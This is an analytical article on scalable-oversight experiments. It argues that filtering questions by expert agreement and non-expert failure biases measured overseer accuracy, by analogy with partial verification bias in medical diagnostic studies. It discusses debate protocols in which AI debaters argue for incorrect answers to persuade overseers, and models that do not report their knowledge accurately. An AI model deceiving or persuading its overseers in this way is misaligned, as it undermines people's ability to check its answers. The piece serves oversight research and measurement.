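# Partial verification bias in oversight question sets filtered by expert agreement

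## Filtered question sets and the medical studies they resemble

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Much of the evidence comes from question-answering experiments in which an overseer, either a person or a weaker AI model, judges whether an answer is right. A stronger AI helps the overseer under a fixed procedure called the oversight protocol. Researchers then count how often the overseer's verdict agrees with the answer key, which is usually the answer that the question's writer marked as correct.

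Researchers often filter the questions before the overseer sees them. They start with a candidate pool of every valid question they collected, and people called validators try to answer these questions before the experiment begins. An expert-agreement filter keeps a question only if enough expert validators match the answer key. A non-expert-failure filter keeps a question only if enough non-expert validators answer it incorrectly. The overseer normally sees only the questions that pass, which are called the kept set.

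Suppose the pool holds 1,000 questions, all with a right answer. The filter keeps 500, and an overseer gets 400 of those right, a score of 80%. Somebody deciding whether to trust the protocol would like to know the full-pool accuracy, meaning the score on all 1,000, but the experiment doesn't measure it. It could be anywhere from 40%, if the overseer would have missed every dropped question, to 90%, if the overseer would have got them all right. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody can tell from the 80% alone where in that range the full-pool accuracy falls.

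Medical statisticians face a similar problem. They often have to estimate a diagnostic test's accuracy using only the patients whose true condition was confirmed, and the estimate comes out wrong, sometimes badly. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. Whether it helps with filtered question sets depends on how closely those sets resemble the medical studies.

### Sandwiching

Many oversight experiments follow a design called sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed taking a model whose ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people, then finding ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. She had in mind "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, that have no simple automatic score.

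Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a working procedure. The non-experts use the model however the protocol allows, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The model has most of the relevant knowledge but cannot be relied on to report it accurately. The experts only grade the result at the end. The non-experts represent everyone in a future where AI systems are more capable than people, who will have no sure way of checking those systems and no experts to grade the results.

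Bowman and colleagues used answer keys instead of live experts in their own trial. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. They scored 57% unaided and 75% when they could chat with a language model. A published estimate put a committee of experts at 90%. The oversight gap, meaning expert accuracy minus unaided non-expert accuracy, was therefore about 33 points, and the chat recovered a little over half of it. That fraction is rough because the expert figure was not measured on the same questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, with expert supervision as the benchmark, to study people who ask an AI to build software they could not specify or check themselves.

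An oversight experiment needs questions whose answers are known with confidence. If experts disagree on an answer, the researcher cannot tell whether the overseer's verdict was correct. The experiment also needs questions that non-experts cannot answer alone, because an overseer who already knows the answer will do well even under a useless protocol.

Researchers take steps to ensure that overseers can't already answer the questions unaided. Bowman and colleagues excluded from their results two of their ten participants who did too well unaided (84% on one task, 89% on the other), and conceded that this was "a real but unavoidable selection effect". Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, selected the questions instead. They asked about science-fiction stories that the overseer could not read, and used only questions that every validator with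 unlimited time had answered correctly and most validators with 45 seconds had missed. As intended, overseers began 91% of the debates with a credence between 45% and 55%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know. They also asked each overseer for a verdict both before and after the debate, which let them measure the gain against what people believed at the start. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

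These are sensible requirements for an experiment, but a filter that enforces them removes questions for reasons that are probably related to how hard the questions are to judge.

### Diagnostic accuracy and partial verification

A diagnostic accuracy study, in the description that *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* gives, compares the results of a medical test with a reference standard. The test under study is the index test, say a blood test. The reference standard is the best available way of finding out whether the patient really has the disease, say a biopsy. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, define the four usual measures for a test with a yes-or-no result:

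- Sensitivity is the probability that the test comes out positive when the disease is present.
- Specificity is the probability that the test comes out negative when the disease is absent.
- The positive predictive value is the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease.
- The negative predictive value is the probability that a patient with a negative result does not have it.

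Sensitivity and specificity describe how likely a test result is given the patient's true condition, while predictive values describe how likely the condition is given the result, which is what a doctor reading a lab report wants to know. Selective checking can severely distort one pair of measures without affecting the other.

Reference standards tend to be expensive or unpleasant, so doctors do not apply them to everyone. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) mentions a prostate cancer study in which doctors recommended a biopsy only for men with high blood levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) or an abnormal physical examination. This is partial verification, in which every patient takes the index test but only some receive the reference standard.

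In Alonzo's invented example, 1,000 people take a screening test, and 100 of them have the disease. The test detects 80 of the 100 and correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors then check everyone who tested positive but only one in ten of those who tested negative. The checked group includes all 80 detected cases but only 2 of the 20 missed cases, so sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or about 98%. The group also includes all 90 false positives but only 81 of the 810 correctly cleared people, so specificity appears to be about 47%.

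The predictive values are the same whether one counts everybody or only the people the doctors checked, because the doctors checked a representative sample of the people with each result. Either way, 47% of people with a positive result have the disease and 98% of people with a negative result are healthy. But accuracy, the share of people the test classifies correctly, does change, and it is the medical counterpart of the number that oversight experiments report. It is 89% in the full thousand and 64% among the 253 people the doctors checked.

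Doctors are generally more likely to check positive results than negative ones. Leaving out the unchecked patients then inflates sensitivity and deflates specificity, as in Alonzo's example. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports the same effect.

Statisticians' options depend on why the truth is missing. They call it missing at random if the decision to establish the truth depends only on things observed for every patient. Despite the name, that decision can follow a fixed rule. The prostate rule is an example, provided the men follow the advice, because every man's PSA level and examination result are on file. The truth is missing not at random if the decision also depends on the truth itself or on something unobserved. This happens when a cardiologist skips the confirming scan because a patient looks healthy to her, for reasons she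 doesn't record.

A further condition is overlap, which means that every type of case must have some chance of being checked. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of heart screening in children, meets this condition because all the children who screened positive got the confirming ultrasound, as did a stratified random sample of those who screened negative. A commentary on *Diagnostic efficacy of fecal markers combined with alarm symptoms* discusses a case where overlap fails or nearly fails, because doctors did not routinely examine the bowel of a child who had neither alarm symptoms nor a raised stool marker. Overlap can fail even when results are missing at random. Here, the symptoms and marker were in the records, so the decision to examine may have depended only on recorded data, but there was almost no evidence about what an examination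 of those children would have found.

### How far the parallel goes

The two kinds of study correspond like this:

| Diagnostic accuracy study | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question, with a proposed answer |
| Index test result, positive or negative | Overseer's verdict, accept or reject |
| Disease status | Whether the proposed answer is correct |
| Verification by the reference standard | Survival of the filter |

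Some oversight experiments fit the table directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model sees a problem and a stronger model's answer and decides whether the answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in deployment, too, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In a debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks one, the analyst can name either answer as the proposed one and count a vote for it as acceptance. Sensitivity is then the share of correct answers the overseer accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers the overseer rejects.

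The analogy is weakest in the last row of the table. In the medical studies, every patient takes the index test, and some lack only a confirmed diagnosis. Arifin and Yusof illustrate their methods on 2,688 patients who all had a heart scan, of whom 471 went on to the invasive examination that establishes the diagnosis. The scan results for the other 2,217 can still be used. A dropped question usually has no corresponding verdict from the overseer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) took their questions only from the filtered part of a reading-comprehension set, so their overseer never judged the rest. If anything, the situation is reversed, because a dropped question has a diagnosis of sorts in the writer's answer key but no test result.

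The timing also differs. Doctors decide whom to check after seeing the test result, which biases sensitivity upward and specificity downward. Filtering happens before the overseer sees the questions and depends on what the validators did. The medical rule of thumb about the direction of the error therefore does not carry over, and the direction for a filtered score has to be determined separately.

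Expert agreement also differs from a biopsy in that experts can agree on a wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how consistently wrong expert judgment can be with the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an aether. In 1880, a question about the aether could have passed an expert-agreement filter with a wrong answer key.

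### Accuracy on which questions?

Michael and colleagues report that overseers were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy, their comparison protocol, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is correct half the time. Both figures measure accuracy on the kept set, which is fine for comparing the protocols on those questions. A correction borrowed from medicine would instead try to recover accuracy on the full pool. No reweighting of the pool is guaranteed to recover accuracy on the tasks that people will really need overseen, because the pool may not contain such tasks at all.

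Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that research on making AI safe is full of fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. An expert-agreement filter largely selects for crisp tasks, because it keeps questions on which experts agree. Cotra originally wanted sandwiching to be used on fuzzy tasks, and Bowman and colleagues list the "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their own result.

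The mix of right and wrong answers changes too, and this affects how often a rejection is correct. Suppose an overseer accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If half the proposed answers are correct, as in the consultancies of Michael and colleagues, about 82% of the rejected answers are wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, only about 19% are wrong, even though the overseer is equally skilled. Medical researchers have a reporting rule meant for this sort of problem. Under *STARD 2015*, a checklist for diagnostic studies, they should state a test's intended use so that readers can interpret its accuracy figures.

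Full-pool accuracy would still be useful to know because the filter drops questions on which expert validators disagreed. These are probably the closest thing in the pool to the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, so an overseer's accuracy on them would be informative, though not conclusive. Including the questions dropped because non-experts could answer them would mostly raise the overseer's score and add little information about the cases that need a protocol.

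## The filtering rules that oversight experiments have used

Much of the evidence on debate comes from one reading-comprehension dataset, QuALITY. Carro and colleagues note that researchers choose it because it makes a gap in ability easy to simulate, even though the reading task isn't particularly complex. Experimenters create the gap by showing the story only to the debaters, not to the overseer. Any experiment that uses QuALITY inherits the dataset's filtering, and the best-known experiments filter the questions further.

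### How QuALITY selects its questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 freelance writers to write multiple-choice questions for *QuALITY* about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Two writers each wrote ten questions per passage, with four answer options per question. Writers earned bonuses for questions that careful readers could answer and hurried readers could not, so they were aiming for such questions before any filtering.

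The validators were 45 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Untimed validators read the whole passage. Three of them answered each training question, and five answered each development or test question. Another five validators attempted every question under a time limit. They read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose. The "experts" and non-experts in QuALITY therefore come from the same pool of workers, but the non-experts didn't have time to read the whole passage.

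After each question, the untimed validators also said whether it was answerable and unambiguous. They could say yes, or object that two or more options were equally correct, or object that the question was unclear or unrelated to the passage. Pang and colleagues kept a question if it met two conditions:

- One option got more than half of the votes. They combined the untimed validators' answers with the writer's, but never let the writer's answer break a tie.
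- Most of the untimed validators called the question answerable and unambiguous.

Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) passed, and the other 883 did not enter the final dataset. The expert-agreement filter is mild, because a training question can pass even if one of its three untimed validators chose a different answer.

The winning option becomes the answer key. It differs from the writer's answer for 274 of the 7,620 questions, or about 4%. Writers make mistakes, so it is reasonable to let validators help set the key, but a validator's agreement with the key is then not independent evidence that the key is right. If all the untimed validators misread a story in the same way, their misreading becomes the key and they all score 100%.

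In QuALITY, the timed validators' answers determine how the dataset is divided, not which questions enter it. A question goes into the HARD subset if most of its timed validators (at least three of the five) got it wrong, and is labeled EASY otherwise. HARD holds 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the total. QuALITY is therefore filtered for non-expert failure only when later researchers use HARD alone, as oversight researchers have tended to do.

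Individual untimed validators also judged HARD questions answerable and unambiguous slightly less often than EASY ones (92.8% against 95.1%). This small difference is in the expected direction, because a flaw in a question is one reason people miss it. A researcher who selects questions that non-experts get wrong will therefore collect some extra bad questions, which is a reason to require more agreement among the experts as well.

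### Two debate experiments on the HARD questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as debaters and both people and models as overseers. They wanted questions difficult enough for a real debate that still had a clear right answer. They took only the science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, because overseers were unlikely to have read them. A question then had to pass five rules:

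1. Every untimed validator chose the right answer.
2. Fewer than half of the timed validators did.
3. Every untimed validator called the question answerable and unambiguous.
4. The untimed validators' average rating of how much of the text the answer requires was at least 1.5.
5. The writer's answer matched the one that won the vote.

The first and third rules require unanimity instead of a majority, which makes the expert-agreement filter much stricter than QuALITY's own. The fifth rule partly fixes the circularity in the answer key by removing the questions where the validators outvoted the writer. The fourth rule, which doesn't depend on whether either kind of validator failed, removes questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle. Debate probably works best on these questions, because the honest debater only has to quote the relevant text.

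Khan and colleagues also cut each question from four options to two, keeping the right answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that untimed validators had picked as the most tempting. The overseer's task therefore differs from the one used for filtering. A timed validator had four options and 45 seconds with the text, so blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time. An unaided overseer has two options and no text, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time. A question that timed validators missed is likely to be hard for such an overseer too, but nobody checked this for each question.

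For the experiments with people, the researchers read every question and removed those that no longer made sense with two options, such as questions with an "all of the above" answer. No overseer could see two questions about the same story, since the first debate might give away the second answer. That left 200 questions, of which 47 formed the final test. The one-question-per-story limit probably accounts for most of the reduction to 200, because the training and development parts of QuALITY together contain only 204 Gutenberg stories. Losing questions to this limit is much less worrying than losing them because experts disagreed, since the limit need not be related to how hard the questions are.

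The overseers went through a selection of their own. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The results were as follows:

| Overseer | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a different set of questions. Khan and colleagues ran that baseline after the main test, collecting 480 judgments on 24 questions, because people who had already judged a debate about a question could not answer it fresh. All of the batches passed the same filter, but the researchers acknowledge that the batches may still differ in difficulty. The small number of questions also makes the average imprecise. If the share of people who guess right has a standard deviation of, say, 25 points across questions, the standard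 error of the average is about 5 points. That is far too small to explain the 28-point gain, but it means the true gain could differ from 28 by several points.

Khan and colleagues also took their expert accuracy figure from earlier work and did not test people who had read the stories. They cite the 89% that Pang and colleagues measured on the HARD questions, and they expect it to be a lower bound for experts on their own set because they kept only questions that every untimed validator had answered correctly. This filter does push the figure up, but it could still be lower than 89% for a single expert. Pang and colleagues measured the accuracy of a majority vote among three new readers on a sample of questions. One reader working alone would probably do worse, and the overseers in the debate experiment worked alone.

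The share of the gap that debate recovered depends a good deal on the expert accuracy assumed. It is 97% (28 of 29 points) if experts would score 89%, and 70% (28 of 40) if they would score 100%. Model overseers require less guesswork because Khan and colleagues measured the accuracy of a model given the full text. It scored 92.5%, compared with 75.6% for the model that saw only the debate. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

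Michael and colleagues had earlier used HARD questions cut to two options, with the same requirement that untimed validators be unanimous. This requirement was stricter for some questions than for others. They drew 59% of their questions from the training part of QuALITY, where three validators had to agree, and 41% from the development part, where five did. If each reader has an 80% chance of getting a tricky question right, three readers will all get it right 51% of the time, but five will do so only 33% of the time. Khan and colleagues also drew on both parts.

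Michael and colleagues also excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two of context. They write that they "restrict our results" to the remaining questions, which suggests that they held debates on some of the questions they excluded. If so, overseer verdicts exist for at least a few excluded questions, which is rare in this literature. Those verdicts would cover only questions that this rule removed, not those on which validators disagreed.

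Their main comparison uses 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. They also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Debate had no advantage there, as overseers were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. They attribute this partly to GPT-4's lack of skill in arguing for wrong answers. A few months later, Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate with AI debaters, using stronger models and selecting the most persuasive of up to 16 candidate arguments.

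Even a unanimous panel did not guarantee a sound answer key. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated about 13% of the answers as arguable or wrong. Counting the fully arguable ones as coin flips, the researchers estimated that a perfect overseer would match the key about 92.5% of the time. They add that the ceiling could be higher, since debaters can often guess which answer the question writer intended even when they disagree with it.

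Khan and colleagues also selected their dataset, which is less visible than filtering its questions. They had first tried debate on ten other benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and overseer. Debate did worse than asking the model directly on all of them except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Giving a weaker overseer stronger debaters did not help either. They concluded that debate needed an overseer who lacked information, and recommended QuALITY to other researchers. This is a sensible way to find a task on which to study a method, and they report the failures openly. But the 88% comes from a filtered set of questions in a dataset chosen partly because debate worked on it, and a reader who sees only that figure would not know this. Reweighting the dropped QuALITY questions would not show how debate performs on the other ten benchmarks.

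### GPQA and mixed collections

GPQA applies both kinds of filter to much harder material. Khan and colleagues describe it as a benchmark by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, with answers that are hard to find on the internet. Its three nested versions are an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and a Diamond set of 198. Researchers who use Diamond usually describe it as the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong. The main set uses looser versions of both conditions.

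Diamond leaves out 348 of the 546 questions, or 64%, whereas QuALITY's own filter removes about 12%. The larger sets are also public, so a researcher can test an overseer on the dropped items. This makes GPQA more useful than most filtered sets for testing a correction. GPQA also models oversight better than QuALITY in one respect, because its expert validators have specialist knowledge that the non-experts lack, whereas anyone can close the gap in QuALITY by spending an hour reading the story.

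Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used both datasets in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks and had AI models play every role. In three of the tasks, including QuALITY and a version of GPQA with an explanatory article, the debaters saw a text that the overseer did not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the overseer saw everything the debaters saw. The researchers also measured how well the overseer did on every task without help.

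Each of those datasets has its own selection history. QuALITY and GPQA used human validators. TruthfulQA chose questions adversarially, to catch anyone inclined to repeat a falsehood. PrOntoQA consists of synthetic logic problems, and in the version that Kenton and colleagues used, the wrong answers are altered copies of right ones. An average across the nine tasks therefore isn't an average over a pool of questions that somebody collected and then filtered, so it would be hard to say what "full-pool accuracy" means for it.

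Kenton and colleagues generally paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, whereas Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong one. A random wrong answer will often be easier to reject, so two experiments can use the same QuALITY question but give overseers tasks of different difficulty, even apart from any differences between the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also clearly beat unaided answering on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, when the overseer was somewhat weaker than the debaters, it had a small advantage over unaided answering or none. This fits the failures Khan and colleagues reported, so the large gains on QuALITY HARD should not be taken as typical. Much of that gain depends on overseers who start out doing little better than guessing, which hiding the story and selecting HARD questions are meant to ensure.

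### Recording beliefs instead of dropping questions

To handle overseers who already know the answer, Carro and colleagues recorded what each overseer believed before the debate. They aimed to have about as many overseers with the wrong general belief as with the right one, rather than looking for questions that non-experts fail.

The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, for 100 data points. Each pair contains a true claim and a plausible false one that matches it in length and detail. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into them and then lost interest.

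Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Those who chose correctly formed the "grounded" group, and the others formed the "erroneous" group. Participants then chose between the two specific claims and stated their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again.

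Altogether there were 507 human judgments over five experimental conditions. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of these, in which 92 people each judged a single debate on the claim they had been asked about. Nineteen of the 92 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four switched the other way. Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief:

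| General belief before the debate | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ("grounded") | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Wrong ("erroneous") | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

In the consultancy condition, with 80 people, accuracy slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%. That change is well within what chance would produce.

The even split between the groups is partly artificial. Carro and colleagues say that the groups were already reasonably balanced, and that where they weren't, a script removed random responses from the larger group. This is also a filter, but a much more benign one than dropping questions on which experts disagree. The researchers know each person's group and removed people at random within it, so those who remain can represent those removed.

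Readers can therefore adjust the published figures to a different population. Suppose that 80% of the public held the right general belief. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives an accuracy of about 53% before the debate and 65% after it, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. This adjustment corrects only for the balancing step. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people, and some of those missing from the final sample had failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Those people might not have judged the debates as well as the others did.

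The design also has weaknesses. No domain experts verified the statements, so the answer key depends on how well the researchers read their sources. The researchers dropped no questions for being too easy, but they chose topics that few people know and wrote the false claims to be convincing, which serves much the same purpose at an earlier stage. They also required every topic to have an identifiable truth, so disputed questions are missing from this experiment too. Because those questions never entered a candidate pool, there is no record of which ones were left out.

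The results for AI overseers show why other researchers prefer to filter. When the models were not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before the debate and 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% and fell to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy that starts this high can fall much further under a harmful protocol than it can rise under a useful one.

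A 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues is the most similar to this design. According to Carro and colleagues, it also divided overseers by their prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and it required claims to be verifiable from reliable sources.

### The rules compared

The table lists each selection rule and what happened to the questions that failed it. For the two debate experiments on HARD questions, most of the dropped items are still available in the labelled parts of QuALITY, along with the validators' ratings, so someone could run the same debates on them. However, the final dataset of 6,737 questions does not include the 883 that Pang and colleagues removed at the start.

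| Question set or experiment | What experts had to do | What non-experts had to do | Size | Dropped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, all | Most call the question answerable; one option gets over half the votes | Nothing | 6,737 of 7,620 questions | 883, not in the final dataset |
| QuALITY HARD | As above | At least 3 of 5 timed validators wrong | 3,360 of 6,737 questions | 3,377 EASY questions, still in the dataset |
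| Michael and colleagues | All untimed validators right | As for HARD | 413 debates and consultancies | Mostly still in QuALITY; overseers may have judged a few |
| Khan and colleagues | All untimed validators right, and all call the question unambiguous | Fewer than half of timed validators right | 200 questions for human overseers, 47 in the final test | Mostly still in QuALITY; not shown to human overseers |
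| GPQA Diamond | Both expert validators right | Most non-expert validators wrong | 198 of 546 questions | 348, public in the extended set |
| Kenton and colleagues | Depends on the source dataset | Depends on the source dataset | 128 questions for each of 9 tasks | Depends on the source dataset |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing; the researchers set the key from published sources | State a belief before the debate | 100 pairs of claims, 507 human judgments | No questions dropped for being easy; some surplus responses removed at random |

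## How filtering changes measured accuracy and the oversight gap

An overseer's accuracy on the full pool is a weighted average of two numbers, accuracy on the kept questions and accuracy on the dropped ones:

full-pool accuracy = (share kept × accuracy on kept) + (share dropped × accuracy on dropped)

The shares count only answerable questions, since nobody can be right about a question that has no right answer. Rearranging gives the error in a kept-set score:

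kept-set accuracy − full-pool accuracy = share dropped × (accuracy on kept − accuracy on dropped)

The error is therefore large only if the filter drops many questions and the overseer does much better or worse on them. QuALITY's filter dropped about 12% of its questions. If an overseer would score 20 points lower on those than on the kept questions, the kept-set score is a little over 2 points too high. GPQA Diamond leaves out 64% of the extended set, so the same 20-point difference would make the score almost 13 points too high.

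The identity applies to experts and unaided non-experts as well as to aided overseers. But using it requires a sound measure of accuracy on the kept questions, and for validators the measure often isn't sound. Validators' answers determine which questions are kept, and researchers sometimes reuse those answers to report expert or non-expert accuracy. The reported score then changes partly because the mix of questions has really changed and partly because the filter has selected lucky or unlucky answers (selection on noise).

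### Selection on noise

Suppose 1,000 questions are equally difficult. Each expert has a 65% chance of answering any one of them correctly, each non-expert has a 34% chance, and people answer independently. No filter can make this set harder or easier, because the questions are interchangeable.

According to Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, GPQA Diamond includes a question only if the experts answer it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts does. Two experts who are each right 65% of the time will both be right on 42% of the questions (0.65 × 0.65). Their recorded accuracy on those questions is 100%, whatever their real ability.

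For the non-experts, the 1,000 questions divide up like this:

| Non-experts who were right, out of three | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | Kept |
| One | 444 | Kept |
| Two | 229 | Dropped |
| Three | 39 | Dropped |

On the kept questions, the non-experts gave 444 right answers out of about 2,200, so their recorded accuracy is 20%. On the dropped questions it is 72%. The filter sorted the questions by chance differences in the answers, although these figures make it look as if it sorted them by difficulty. If a new group of people answered the kept questions, the experts would again score 65% and the non-experts 34%. Filtering has increased the recorded gap between them from 31 points to 80, while the real gap is still 31.

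Real questions differ in difficulty, so filtering also changes the mix of easier and harder questions. Suppose each expert has an 85% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, which averages 65%. Both experts will be right on 72% of the easier questions but only 20% of the harder ones. The easier questions therefore make up 78% of the kept set, and new experts would score 76% on it. Of the 35-point rise from 65% to 100%, 11 points come from the change in the mix and 24 from noise.

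If *p* is the chance that an expert gets a particular question right, then on questions that two experts both got right, new experts will score the average of *p*³ divided by the average of *p*². This equals *p* when every question has the same *p*. Two answers per question are enough to estimate the average of *p*² but not of *p*³, so a researcher needs a third expert's answers to find out how much of the rise is real.

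### The published scores of GPQA's validators

Reported human scores on GPQA differ considerably depending on the question set. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives 65% for experts, or 74% after adjusting for flaws the experts identified in retrospect. Non-experts scored 34%, despite having web access and spending an average of over half an hour per question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 81.2% for expert validators on the Diamond subset.

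Part of that 16-point rise is probably real, since filtering for expert agreement favors questions that experts find easier. But if the 81.2% comes from the same people whose answers were used to select the questions, part of the rise is noise, and we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

The 81.2% is also hard to reconcile with the usual description of Diamond as questions that both experts answered correctly, which would put their accuracy at 100%. With two validators per question, 81.2% means that one of the two was wrong on about 38% of the questions, assuming they never both missed the same one. Either the rule let in some questions that one expert got wrong, or the figure includes answers from other people.

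In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its model o1 outscored them, with 77.3%. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. If the questions were selected partly on noise, we would expect these experts to score lower than the experts whose answers were used to choose the questions. This is weak evidence, though, because the new experts worked under different conditions and may have been less good at the task or less motivated.

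The choice of baseline has already affected claims about AI progress. OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on this benchmark. Stanford HAI uses a baseline of 81.2%, so it names a later model, o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024. Each claim is correct for the baseline it uses. The choice matters less now because the top model on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%.

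That leaderboard also lists human scores of 65% and 34% on Diamond, but these almost certainly belong to a larger set. If no more than one of three non-experts was right on any question, their average on Diamond can't be above 33.3%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* attaches the two figures to the 448-question main set. The 546-question extended set seems more likely, because an essay on an NYU website says up to 26% of that set's questions may be mistaken, and the adjusted expert score of 74% leaves 26%. A later OpenAI post on science benchmarks uses 70% as the expert baseline for GPQA without naming a subset. Someone looking up expert accuracy on GPQA could therefore find 65%, 70%, 74% or 81%.

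### The gain and the share of the gap recovered

Oversight researchers can report a protocol's benefit as a gain (aided accuracy minus unaided accuracy) or as the share of the oversight gap that the protocol recovers. Filtering can raise one of these measures while lowering the other.

Imagine an aided overseer who scores 60% on GPQA's extended set and also 60% on Diamond. The equal scores are an assumption, and real overseers would probably not do equally well on both. For the extended set, take 65% and 34% as the baselines. For Diamond, take 81.2% for the experts and, for the non-experts, the 20% from the equal-difficulty example:

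| | Extended set | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 81.2% |
| Unaided non-experts | 34% | 20% (assumed) |
| Oversight gap | 31 points | 61 points |
| Aided overseer (assumed) | 60% | 60% |
| Gain | 26 points | 40 points |
| Share of the gap recovered | 84% | 65% |

The gain is 50% larger on Diamond than on the extended set and the share recovered is 19 points lower, even though the overseer's score is the same on both. These differences don't depend much on the assumed non-expert average of 20%. The Diamond rule allows any average from 0% to 33%, and across that range the gain is at least 27 points and the share recovered is between 56% and 74%. A protocol therefore looks better when its gain is reported on Diamond and its share recovered is reported on the extended set.

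If the filter only lowered the non-experts' score to 20%, the share recovered would rise from 84% to 89%, but if it only raised the experts' score to 81.2%, the share would fall from 84% to 55%. When a filter does both, the result depends on which baseline moves more relative to the aided score.

Removing questions that really are easy, by contrast, can increase the gain and the gap without changing the share of the gap recovered. Suppose experts, unaided non-experts and aided overseers all score 90% on half of the pool, while on the other half they score 90%, 30% and 66% respectively. Over the whole pool the gain is 18 points and the gap is 30, so the protocol recovers 60% of the gap. Dropping the easy half doubles the gain to 36 points and the gap to 60, so the share stays at 60%. The share for a pool is an average of the shares for its parts, weighted by the number of questions times the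 gap, so questions with no gap don't affect it. This makes the share recovered the better measure if a filter only removes easy questions, but it is badly distorted if the expert baseline comes from the experts who did the filtering.

Testing new participants avoids the problem of noise. Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on overseers who had not been QuALITY validators, so selection on noise doesn't inflate their 28-point gain. The 89% expert baseline they borrowed also came from new readers. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, likewise took its human baseline from experts who had not helped build it.

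### The aided overseer's own score

An aided overseer usually doesn't take part in the filtering, so noise in the validators' answers doesn't directly bias the overseer's score. The score still depends on which questions the filter keeps, and the two common filters are likely to move it in opposite directions.

An expert-agreement filter probably raises measured accuracy in debate. If careful readers all choose the same answer, good evidence probably supports it, and an honest debater can point to that evidence. Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters won over the overseer more easily when arguing for the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. They take this as support for a central assumption behind debate, that telling the truth is easier than lying. But they tested it only on questions that had passed their strict expert-agreement filter. If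 two options are both defensible, the debater with the "wrong" one can make a much stronger case, and the advantage may shrink or disappear.

A non-expert-failure filter probably lowers the score. It keeps questions on which people lack the relevant knowledge or have a misconception, and help doesn't fully make up for that. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with the wrong general belief were still far less accurate after the debate than those who began with the right one.

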